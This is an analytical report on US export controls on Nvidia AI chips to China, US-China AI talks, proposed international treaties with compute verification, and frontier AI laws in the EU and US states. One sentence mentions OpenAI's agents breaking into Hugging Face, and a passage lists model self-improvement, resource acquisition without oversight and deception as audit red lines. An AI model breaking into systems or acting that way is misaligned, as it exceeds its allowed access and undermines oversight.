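Nvidia once had about 95% of China's market for advanced chips and earned 13% of its revenue there, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated that the Chinese AI market would be worth $50bn in 2026. This gives Nvidia good reason to lobby. Senator Jim Banks says the company spent $5m and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat his GAIN AI Act, which would have let American customers buy chips before Chinese ones, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The White House supported Nvidia's campaign, and Congress left the measure out of the 2025 defence bill. If Nvidia could make $25bn in profit from a $50bn market, spending $5m to raise its chance of access by just one in 5,000 would be worthwhile.

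A seller also has reason not to ask too many questions about its customers. Suppose it makes a $500m profit on a $1bn sale to a company that may pass the chips to China. American law allows a civil fine of up to twice the value of an illegal sale, or $2bn here, so the seller would turn the sale down only if it expected at least a 25% chance of paying the maximum. Many of the rules apply only if the seller knew, or had reason to know, where the chips were going. Checking carelessly therefore makes the seller less likely to lose the sale and leaves the government with less evidence against it.

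### How Nvidia redesigned its chips

The American rules rank chips by total processing performance, which is roughly the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. The H100, for example, can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is about 15,800. Nvidia responded to each limit with a chip that fell just outside it, until the government began to relax the limits:

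| Date | American rule on sales to China | What Nvidia did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence for chips that score at least 4,800 and exchange data at 600 gigabytes a second or more | Made the A800 and H800, which exchange data at 400 |
| October 2023 | Licence for chips that score at least 4,800, however slowly they exchange data | Made the H20, which scores about 2,400 |
| April 2025 | Licence for the H20 as well | Wrote off $4.5bn and lobbied for a reversal |
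| August 2025 | H20 licences in return for 15% of the revenue | Offered the H20 again, but Beijing discouraged purchases |
| December 2025 | H200 licences for approved customers in return for 25% of the revenue | Offered the H200, which scores about 15,800 |

These redesigns were legal, and any government that sets a numerical limit should expect companies to design products just below it. The 2022 limit was poorly chosen, because the H800 was still very useful for training. Nvidia gave up more performance with the H20, although the chip's ample memory made it good at running trained models. In the H200 decision, the government instead loosened its controls after months of lobbying by Huang, allowing a chip about six times as powerful as the H20.

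### The government's share of the revenue

The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government collects its 25% by routing the chips through the United States on their way to China. An independent inspector examines them there, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that this route added to Beijing's worries about hidden vulnerabilities in the chips.

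The charge gives the government a financial interest in approving sales. If 880,000 chips sold for $25,000 each, the government would receive $5.5bn, but it would receive nothing if it refused every licence. The charge is the same for a military supplier as for an online shop, whereas a tax on harm, of the kind Pigou proposed, would be higher for the military supplier. It also applied only to chips licensed for China. A Chinese company could rent the same chips in Malaysia without the US government receiving anything, so the charge made renting more attractive.

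There is little evidence that the money itself influenced decisions. It goes to the Treasury, while the Commerce Department issues the licences. The Treasury also helped write the stricter November 2026 rule on overseas rentals, although the government earned nothing from those rentals. Congress could remove the conflict of interest by charging a fixed fee that covered only the cost of inspections.

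### Many approvals and few deliveries

The Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, according to licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee's chairman released on 19 November. None had shipped by then. Lau and colleagues report that Tencent could buy 150,000 chips and Alibaba 75,000, and that both are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Tencent's total was twice the per-customer limit of 75,000 H200s that Khaleej Times had reported, though the records also include AMD chips.

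Beijing was the main obstacle to sales of Nvidia's H200 chips in China. China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, also had to approve each purchase. In July a US official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, together about 2% of the number Washington had approved by May. Beijing wanted buyers to keep most of the rest in Hong Kong, which does not have enough data centres to run them. Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China.

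The United States approved enough chips for eight clusters of 100,000, each about the size that leading American laboratories now use, but China kept most of those chips out. The low number of deliveries is therefore not evidence that American controls worked.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, began as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business. Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least $4.6bn of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. That made Megaspeed Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia. American officials suspect the company of diverting chips to China, which it denies.

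The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to the company a month later, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. The department did not add Megaspeed to its Entity List until 23 November 2026. Suppliers to companies on the list need a licence, which the department normally refuses. By then Huang had briefly lost his job over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect of spying for China. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that Commerce agents investigated for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure.

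Nvidia acted against Megaspeed 17 months before the government did, but only after officials had asked for Nvidia's records. This suggests that a seller can cut off a suspicious customer quickly once it expects someone to examine its sales. The government's delay also shows that an investigation achieves little if it does not lead to a decision. Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill that would have forced a decision on Megaspeed within 30 days.

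It is unclear how much the listing adds. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the listing omits a footnote that normally extends such bans to foreign-made products, and Nvidia's chips are made mainly in Taiwan. The department says all exports of advanced AI chips to Megaspeed are now unlawful. *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, in Tom's Hardware, largely supports the department's view, because another rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made. The omission probably matters more for less advanced chips.

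### Renting chips abroad

Export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the best chips but apparently not from renting them. A 2023 rule barred exports of advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not specify whether this included a Chinese customer who only rented computing time. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became among the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

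The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released an interim rule on renting out AI chips on 16 November 2026, which took effect three days later. Anyone supplying advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will provide a Chinese company with computing power above a total score of 12 million, or about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The limit is strict, at less than 1% of a 100,000-chip cluster. The rule also covers chips already in place if a data centre later starts renting them to Chinese customers. Data centres that were already doing so have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, and applies to China and other countries under American arms embargoes.

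Under the rule, a seller gains less by not knowing how its chips will be used. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if a data centre withholds information about its customers, the law presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use. In the earlier example, this raises the chance of a fine, making the $1bn sale less attractive. Data centres must check who owns their customers, because a Chinese company could otherwise rent the chips through a subsidiary.

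Shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the recipient is an American company and the seller reports the shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warns that countries tolerating evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls. These threats give governments that profit from data centres a reason to police them.

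A court might still strike down part of the rule. The bureau previously advised that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and it supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The House has passed the bill. The bureau now says that the 2023 rule prohibited these rentals all along, a claim that Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls contestable.

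Earlier in November, Nvidia had told data centres that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. Under Nvidia's limit, a data centre with 100,000 chips could have rented up to 49,000 of them to Chinese customers, about 65 times the federal threshold.

### Checking where chips are

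A chip can help to prove where it is by answering a coded message from a server at a known location. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within five milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,500 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 750 kilometres of the server. It cannot be in Beijing, which is more than 4,000 kilometres away. A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but it can seem closer only if someone has stolen the code it uses to identify itself.

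A smuggler could disconnect the chip, but the missing signal would alert the seller. Location checks therefore make it harder for a seller to claim it did not know its chips had gone missing. They cannot show who is renting a chip, so they cannot replace customer checks. Nvidia recently said it would require some overseas cloud companies to verify the location of its chips, and its board has set up a committee to oversee export compliance, according to Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*.

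A chipmaker that chose to track its chips might lose customers who dislike being tracked. A legal requirement would remove that disadvantage relative to other American chipmakers, but it might also drive Chinese customers away from legal purchases, since the Chinese government summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged "backdoors" in the H20.

### The chip bills in Congress

Congressional leaders have agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill. Eastland reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, agreed on 3 December 2026. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for more than half a century.

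| Bill | Main effect | Effect on sellers |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bans sales of the most advanced chips to China, and remote access to them | Leaves no licence to lobby for unless Congress changes the law |
| Chip Security Act | Requires a way to tell which country a chip is in | Makes careless sales easier to discover |
| MATCH Act | Restricts sales of chipmaking equipment to China | Costs equipment makers sales, but slows Nvidia's Chinese rivals |

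Kasanmascheff (2026) reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the AI OVERWATCH Act, as introduced, would have given Congress 30 days to block certain licences. The newer version is a ban. Lau and colleagues describe it as permanent, but Faisal (2026) says in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that it would last at least 18 months. A temporary ban would give Nvidia a reason to keep lobbying and to hold stock until the ban ended. A ban could also raise the price of smuggled chips, so it would depend on the location checks in the Chip Security Act working well.

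The MATCH Act would mainly affect companies like ASML, which expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. The Act depends on the cooperation of other governments, since China could otherwise buy chipmaking equipment from an unrestricted competitor.

### Do the controls buy time?

Supporters argue that China cannot yet make enough good chips of its own. The best evidence is a leaked transcript of DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, speaking to investors in May 2026. According to the transcript, which DeepSeek has not confirmed, he wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model but received 16,000, and he expected the shortage to last around three years. DeepSeek had earlier failed to train a model on Huawei chips and returned to Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies increasingly use domestic chips to run models but still rely on Nvidia to train them. If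 so, the Nvidia H200s that reach China help most with training, which the controls are meant to slow.

Opponents argue that the controls speed up China's efforts to replace American chips. Beijing subsidises Huawei and other domestic chipmakers, and Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, warned that these companies could disrupt the global industry over the long term, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*. Nvidia also loses revenue it could spend on research. In August it reportedly held about 500,000 unsold H200s, most of which it had made for Chinese customers. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) opposes attaching the chip bills to the defence bill because he thinks they would harm the American industry.

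The events of 2026 weaken the argument that selling more chips would keep China dependent on Nvidia. Washington approved the sale of hundreds of thousands, but Beijing let in only a few and reserved most of the market for domestic companies. Beijing would probably have supported Huawei whatever Washington did, although the controls gave it a stronger reason to do so and gave Huawei a captive market. The case for controls is therefore fairly strong for the next few years and much weaker after that, when China may be able to make enough chips for itself.

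Whether a delay in China reduces the danger from AI depends on how American developers use the extra time. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that knows it has a larger lead takes more care, and Amodei argues that tighter controls would give American companies room to slow down. But no export rule requires them to do so. They could use the time to test their models, or use chips no longer sold to China to train the next ones sooner.

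## International agreement on advanced AI

Unlike export controls, an agreement between governments could restrain American developers as well as Chinese ones. So far governments have signed one treaty on AI, which would hardly affect a frontier developer, and the United States and China have agreed to talk. Researchers have designed much stronger agreements, but neither country wants to slow down.

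### What governments have put in writing

In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence requires its parties to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed on the first day, but the convention does not bind signatories until they ratify it. It takes effect about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. At the end of 2025 it had not met that threshold. China took no part in the negotiations.

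The convention would do little to change a company's decision about releasing an AI system, even if every signatory ratified it. Members must apply its rules to public authorities but may choose other measures for private companies. It does not cover national defence, and it generally exempts research on systems not yet in use, which would include most frontier training. Members must consider whether to ban uses of AI that violate human rights, but they don't have to ban any. They report to one another on their progress, and there are no inspectors or fines.

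The United Nations General Assembly created two bodies on AI in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who summarise research every year without recommending particular policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies and others. Neither body deals with military AI or can make rules. The panel could still be useful, because experts disagree widely about AI and scientific agreement helped the Montreal Protocol succeed. But the United States voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026.

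### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The two leading AI powers have dealt with each other separately. President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Later agreements went a little further, but officials described some of them only in speech:

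| Meeting in 2026 | What the two sides agreed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| September, Washington | A regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents | Written statements by both governments |
| November, Shenzhen | Humans must take part in military decisions that use AI | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account on television |
| November, Shenzhen | "Joint guardrails" on AI | Trump's remarks to reporters |

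The American and Chinese governments issued almost identical statements in September, and neither government promised to limit anything. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The main differences are that the American text calls the technology "super intelligence" and puts the next exchange "by" November instead of "in" November.

The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power grid, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. But *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House did not define an incident. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asks whether a stolen model would count and who would answer at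 each end. The two governments would probably disagree about stolen models. In September, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "malicious" efforts to copy the abilities of American models by training on their output, and China's commerce ministry replied that this was a common practice.

The channel imposes no direct costs on companies. It may affect them indirectly, because a government cannot warn another about incidents it doesn't know about. The US government now has a diplomatic reason to make developers report incidents quickly, including failures during internal tests.

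Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for pre-release testing of advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that he and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had led a first session in September and that the next would be on 27 November. Shared testing methods could make a later agreement easier to write, since countries cannot set a common limit on a capability they measure differently.

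After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he said no "major military operation" should start without a human, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The second version is much weaker, because it would allow an autonomous drone to choose its own targets once a commander had started the operation. VOA reports that neither version appeared in a written statement. The Chinese account is more general. Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In November 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans should control the decision to use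 nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in writing.

Trump announced the joint guardrails on 20 November without saying what they would be or when anyone would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). A day earlier, he had told leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports. The two statements are compatible if he wants a bilateral deal but no world regulator. However, a company deciding whether to train its next model has no reason yet to expect a new limit.

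### Why neither government wants to slow down

Trump has rejected combining US and Chinese AI efforts, giving as his reason that the United States is ahead. In his view, "whoever wins AI, wins." He said in September that people who wanted to put brakes on AI would stop American progress, and that a country in the lead should not open its technology to others, according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026).

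China objects that a slowdown would keep it behind. After Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development and continued limits on chip sales to China, a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a plan to contain China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). But Guo later said that the United Nations should have a central role in AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

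These objections are different, so one concession would not satisfy both. Trump mainly worries about restraints that bind only American companies, and an agreement with reliable inspections would largely address that concern. It would not resolve Beijing's objection if China still could not buy the chips. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asks what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington restricts China's access to computing power. The problem was clear in November, when the Commerce Department tightened its rules on renting chips abroad three days before the leaders met.

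Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He adds that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to hold talks. That willingness may not last, because the same confidence gives Trump little reason to accept limits.

### Three designs for a stronger agreement

Researchers and executives have proposed agreements that would do more than arrange talks. They differ in how much they ask of companies and in what happens to countries that stay out:

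| Design | Who checks what | States outside | Companies in member states |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI audit authority | International auditors examine developers' models | No penalty | Lose some secrecy, but learn more about rivals |
| Jurisdictional certification | An international body examines governments, which supervise their own companies | Lose trade in AI products and chips | Pay for supervision and keep foreign customers |
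| Draft compute treaty | Inspectors and intelligence agencies track chips and their use | Lose access to chips, and could face sanctions or force | Stop large training runs, but can keep selling many current products |

In *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman proposes an AI audit authority. It would find out how large the leading models are and whether they have crossed certain lines, for example by improving themselves, acquiring resources without human oversight or deceiving people. It would not regulate or build anything. He sees it as a start that governments could later use as the basis for a treaty against the spread of dangerous systems.

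For the illustrative company, an audit raises the chance of a penalty (q in the formula) but not its size. Even a 50% chance of Europe's maximum fine would not stop the company. In a country with no fine, an audit would only embarrass it and expose some of its secrets. However, the company would wait if it believed that all its rivals were waiting, and an international auditor is one of the few bodies that could convince an American company that a Chinese rival is waiting. The authority would therefore be most useful alongside an agreement to slow down. Its weakness is that a government can refuse to let the auditors in.

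### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes trade restrictions on countries that do not meet minimum standards for regulating AI. An International AI Organization would set the standards and certify countries that had adequate laws and enforced them. It would not certify individual companies or models. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export chips to those countries. The organization could make both restrictions a condition of certification, so that a country could not benefit from the system while trading freely with uncertified countries.

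Aviation works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards for how governments supervise their airlines and audits whether governments meet them. If American officials find that a country falls short of those standards, its airlines cannot start new services to the United States. This gives airlines good reason to want a competent regulator at home.

Suppose the illustrative company makes $6bn a year in profit from foreign customers, and meeting the standards costs it $1bn a year. It would lose the $6bn if its country lost its certificate, so it should prefer to pay the $1bn and should lobby its government for strict enough rules rather than against them. Exporters outside the AI industry would lobby for strict rules too, because a carmaker that designs its cars with AI, for example, would also lose customers.

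The threat of losing the certificate works less well on a single company considering cheating. If its breach adds 5% to the chance that the country loses its certificate for a year, the company expects to lose $0.3bn of its own profit, far less than its net gain of $1.5bn from not waiting. Most of the damage would fall on other exporters. The certificate gives a government a reason to enforce its rules, but the government still needs fines or licences that make obeying them worthwhile for each company.

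The import ban would be as hard to apply as the ban ozone negotiators dropped on goods made with CFCs. A customs officer could hardly tell whether an uncertified model had been used to design a shirt. Restrictions on online AI services and on chips would be more practical. Like the ozone treaty, the ban would also need enough countries to join at the start. A bloc without either the United States or China would give up so much trade that other countries might not believe its threat to impose the ban.

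### Limiting training and gathering the chips

The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anybody builds it with current methods. Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty based on this view, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit any training run above 10^24 operations, about a thousandth of what today's leading models use, and any later training of an existing model above 10^23 operations. Smaller runs, down to 10^22 operations, would be legal but monitored.

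To enforce the limits, members would move any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s into registered facilities that inspectors could monitor. The threshold is low because it follows from the limit on training. At 40% of their top speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, while a thousand would need about a month.

The draft also bans research that would make the limits useless, such as finding ways to train powerful models with far less computing. Countries that refused to join would lose access to chips. If one of them tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force. An attack on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start the kind of catastrophe that the treaty is meant to prevent. MIRI's researchers think the danger of superintelligence is great enough to justify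 that risk, though readers who put the danger at 1% will probably disagree.

The treaty would replace companies' decisions about release with a prohibition. A short delay that bound everyone would cost the illustrative company little, but this ban might last for decades, and the industry has invested on the assumption that its products will keep improving. Anthropic, for example, would struggle to pay for the computing it has already ordered if its products could not improve. Nvidia would lose most of the demand that justifies its present size. Companies would save the cost of training new models and could keep selling many current ones, but this would offset little of the loss. The draft includes no subsidy or substitute product that would benefit them as new refrigerants benefited DuPont, so industry would almost certainly oppose the treaty.

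Scher and colleagues accept that governments lack the political will for such a treaty today. Their draft shows what a government would have to do if it became convinced the danger was real, and how much less the other designs would achieve in that case.

### Would anyone notice a secret training run?

A treaty that limits AI training works only if members can't train in secret. In *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements*, Akash Wasil and colleagues (2024) list ten methods for checking compliance, including satellite images, electricity use, customs records, whistleblowers, inspections and devices built into chips. The first three don't need the country's cooperation, but they show only that a data centre exists.

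*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) explains how inspectors could learn what a developer's chips had been doing. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model in its memory, in a form that by itself reveals nothing about the model. The developer would keep a full log of the model's training. Inspectors would then choose some chips at random, repeat small parts of the training and check whether the results matched the records.

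They would not have to examine every chip. If a fraction f of the chips took part in a secret run and inspectors examined k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one would be

1 − (1 − f)^k

Suppose a country has a million registered chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them (1%). Inspectors would have a 95% chance of catching it by checking only 300 chips. This assumes the country cannot forge the records or predict which chips the inspectors will choose.

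Random checks cannot find unregistered chips, but a small hidden cluster would be slow. A country with 10,000 unregistered H100s, which would draw about 12.5 megawatts, would need about eight years to carry out the 10^27 operations used to train one of today's leading models. With 100,000 it would need less than ten months, but that many chips would be difficult to buy and power secretly. Smuggling on the scale American officials suspect at Megaspeed would therefore be a serious threat to the treaty, while the theft of a few hundred chips would not.

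*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) finds that governments could eventually combine six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for instance by protecting whistleblowers. Anyone trying to cheat would have to defeat all six. Much of the equipment still needs development, and hostile governments would have to trust that it contained no hidden spying tools. China's complaint about alleged "backdoors" in the H20 chip suggests how difficult that trust would be to establish. Governments that want the option of a treaty in a few years should fund this work now, even if they don't intend to sign one soon.

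### Cheaper training and military demand

Better verification does not help if developers can train dangerous models with less computing power than the limit. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, the number of operations needed to train an equally capable model would fall from 10^27 to 10^24 in less than seven years. The training would then be legal under the draft treaty, and a thousand hidden chips could complete it in a month.

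MIRI proposes to deal with falling compute needs by lowering the training limit over time and banning research that reduces the compute needed for training. A lower limit would affect more and more ordinary users of chips. The research ban might slow progress considerably, because few people do this work and most of them are known, but it would be far harder to verify than a limit on chips, because ideas can spread through conversation. It would also require governments to police what scientists publish, which many people would oppose even if they supported the rest of the treaty. Falling compute needs are therefore a strong reason to see a training limit as a way to gain several years, not as a permanent solution. Trager and colleagues' design has one advantage here, because its standards could cover capabilities and safeguards as well as training compute, but capabilities and safeguards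 are harder to measure.

Trager and colleagues leave out military AI because governments would be very reluctant to open it to outsiders. Although this makes an agreement easier to sign, it also makes it much easier to evade. A company could carry out a forbidden training run under a defence contract and later use what it learned in its commercial models. The illustrative company would keep most of its $2bn gain, and its government would share the blame. MIRI's draft closes this gap by applying the limits to governments too, but it would require the United States and China to give up what both regard as a source of military power. The understanding that Bessent described in Shenzhen would not help, because it covers how armed forces use AI, not how powerful a model they may train.

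### Would a treaty keep the leaders in front?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep their nuclear weapons and barred other members from acquiring any. India refused to join, calling the treaty discriminatory, and built its own nuclear weapons. A treaty on AI could cause similar resentment.

MIRI's draft applies the same limits to everyone, but it is still open to the objection that it would preserve an American advantage. American companies own most of the best models, and if companies could keep selling models trained with 10^27 operations, a newcomer restricted to 10^24 could not compete. MIRI can fairly reply that the leaders would give up the most valuable thing they expect to build, and that China would be better off in second place in a world without superintelligence than losing a race to build it. This reply will persuade only governments that already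 believe superintelligence is dangerous.

Certification is more promising on this point. Any country that met the standards, including China, could buy chips and sell its AI abroad. That would answer Lee's question, because Beijing would receive computing power in return for accepting supervision. Chinese developers could buy hardware that they now have to rent or smuggle, and Nvidia would regain its Chinese market, so both would have commercial reasons to support the agreement. But certification would also reduce the American lead, which Trump cites as his reason for refusing to slow down. Washington would have to prefer a well-supervised competitor to one held back by a few years, and so far there is no sign that it does.

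## Harmonising laws across jurisdictions

Governments that cannot agree on a treaty can still harmonise their laws by making them the same or compatible. This can stop a company from escaping a rule by moving, and spare it from doing the same work for several regulators. California, New York and Illinois already have very similar laws on frontier AI, and Congress is arguing over whether a federal law should replace them or only add to them.

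### Ways to bring laws closer

A company that dislikes a strict law can move the regulated work elsewhere, or stay and withhold its product from the strict jurisdiction. Suppose one country's rules on training cost a company $300m a year and a neighbouring country has no such rules. If moving costs the equivalent of $200m a year, the company saves $100m a year by leaving.

Identical rules remove this gain if both countries enforce them, because the company would pay $300m in either one. Minimum standards set a level that every country must reach and may exceed. If meeting the minimum costs $150m a year, moving to the neighbour saves only $150m, which is less than the cost of the move, so the company stays. The neighbour's rules can therefore be weaker than the stricter country's, as long as the saving is smaller than the cost of moving.

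Many AI laws apply to anyone who sells a model in the jurisdiction, so a company can't avoid them by moving and can only withhold the model. It would not give up $4bn a year of profit in Europe to save $300m in compliance costs, but it might leave a small country where it earns $100m.

Under mutual recognition, one jurisdiction accepts compliance with another's rules as compliance with its own. This would keep the model on sale in the small country, because selling there would cost almost nothing extra. But it also makes moving more attractive. If one regulator's rules cost $300m a year, another's cost $50m, and each accepts the other's approval, the company can save $250m a year by moving to the lenient regulator and still sell in both places. Mutual recognition is safe only alongside a minimum standard, or between regulators with good reason to trust each other. California's law includes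 a cautious version, under which the state's emergency office may accept a federal incident report instead of its own if the federal requirement is substantially equivalent or stricter.

Countries can share a technical standard for measuring a risk and still set different limits on it. For example, two countries could use the same test of whether an AI model can help someone make a virus, but require different scores to pass. A company would pay for the test only once, so it would have less reason to withhold its model from the second country. But it could still gain by moving to the country whose passing score is easier to meet.

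Rules can also spread without an agreement. Companies often follow European Union rules worldwide when that is cheaper than making a separate product for Europe. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. Suppose European law requires $100m of safety work during the training of any model sold there, and training a second model without that work would cost $200m. A company would do the work once and sell the same model everywhere, so it would gain nothing by moving its headquarters.

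The effect is much weaker for safeguards that a company can switch off by location. If a European rule made the model refuse requests worth $500m a year in other markets, and allowing them there cost $1m, the company would do so. It might instead keep the model out of Europe. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next models that handle both images and text from the EU because the rules were unpredictable.

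It is hard to say how far Europe's AI Act has changed what companies do elsewhere. Leading developers now publish safety frameworks, as the Act's code of practice encourages, but many had promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, before the Act applied to them. American legislators have clearly copied one another. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses California's threshold of 10^26 operations and its definition of a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn in damage.

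### Five sets of rules

The AI Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company can show that it complies with the Act by following the code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to resemble California's law, and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. The first Illinois audits are not due until 2028, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The FRONTIER Act is only a bill, and its row in the table describes the version introduced in July 2026.

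| Law | Who is covered | Usual deadline for reporting an incident | Outside audit | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Models above 10^25 operations, whatever the company's revenue | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | No yearly audit, but the code generally expects outside experts to test models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
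| California SB 53 | Models above 10^26, with more duties if revenue exceeds $500m a year | 15 days | None | $1m per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | 72 hours | None | $1m, then $3m for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | 72 hours | Yearly | $1m, then $3m for later violations |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Models above 10^26, with more duties above $50m in revenue and at $1bn in AI spending over three years | 72 hours | Yearly, plus a licensed verifier's report every six months for the largest companies | $1m per violation per day, or $10m for defying an emergency order |

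The American state and federal thresholds look similar but cover different companies. A developer that has revenue of $600m a year and has spent $800m on AI in three years would have to publish a safety framework under the state laws but not under the federal bill. One that has earned $60m in three years and spent $3bn on AI would need a framework under the federal bill but not under the state laws. The Commerce Department could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, even as training becomes more efficient.

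The largest companies under the bill are those with more than $5bn in revenue and at least $10bn in AI spending over three years. A licensed verifier would judge whether their safety plans were adequate, which the Illinois auditor does not do. But the bill treats safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The illustrative model, with an expected harm of $10bn, would pass if its expected benefits were $11bn, even if a short delay could remove most of the danger at little cost. A better test would compare releasing the model now with releasing it later.

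The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend the training, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order could last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals. None of the three state laws gives officials a comparable power.

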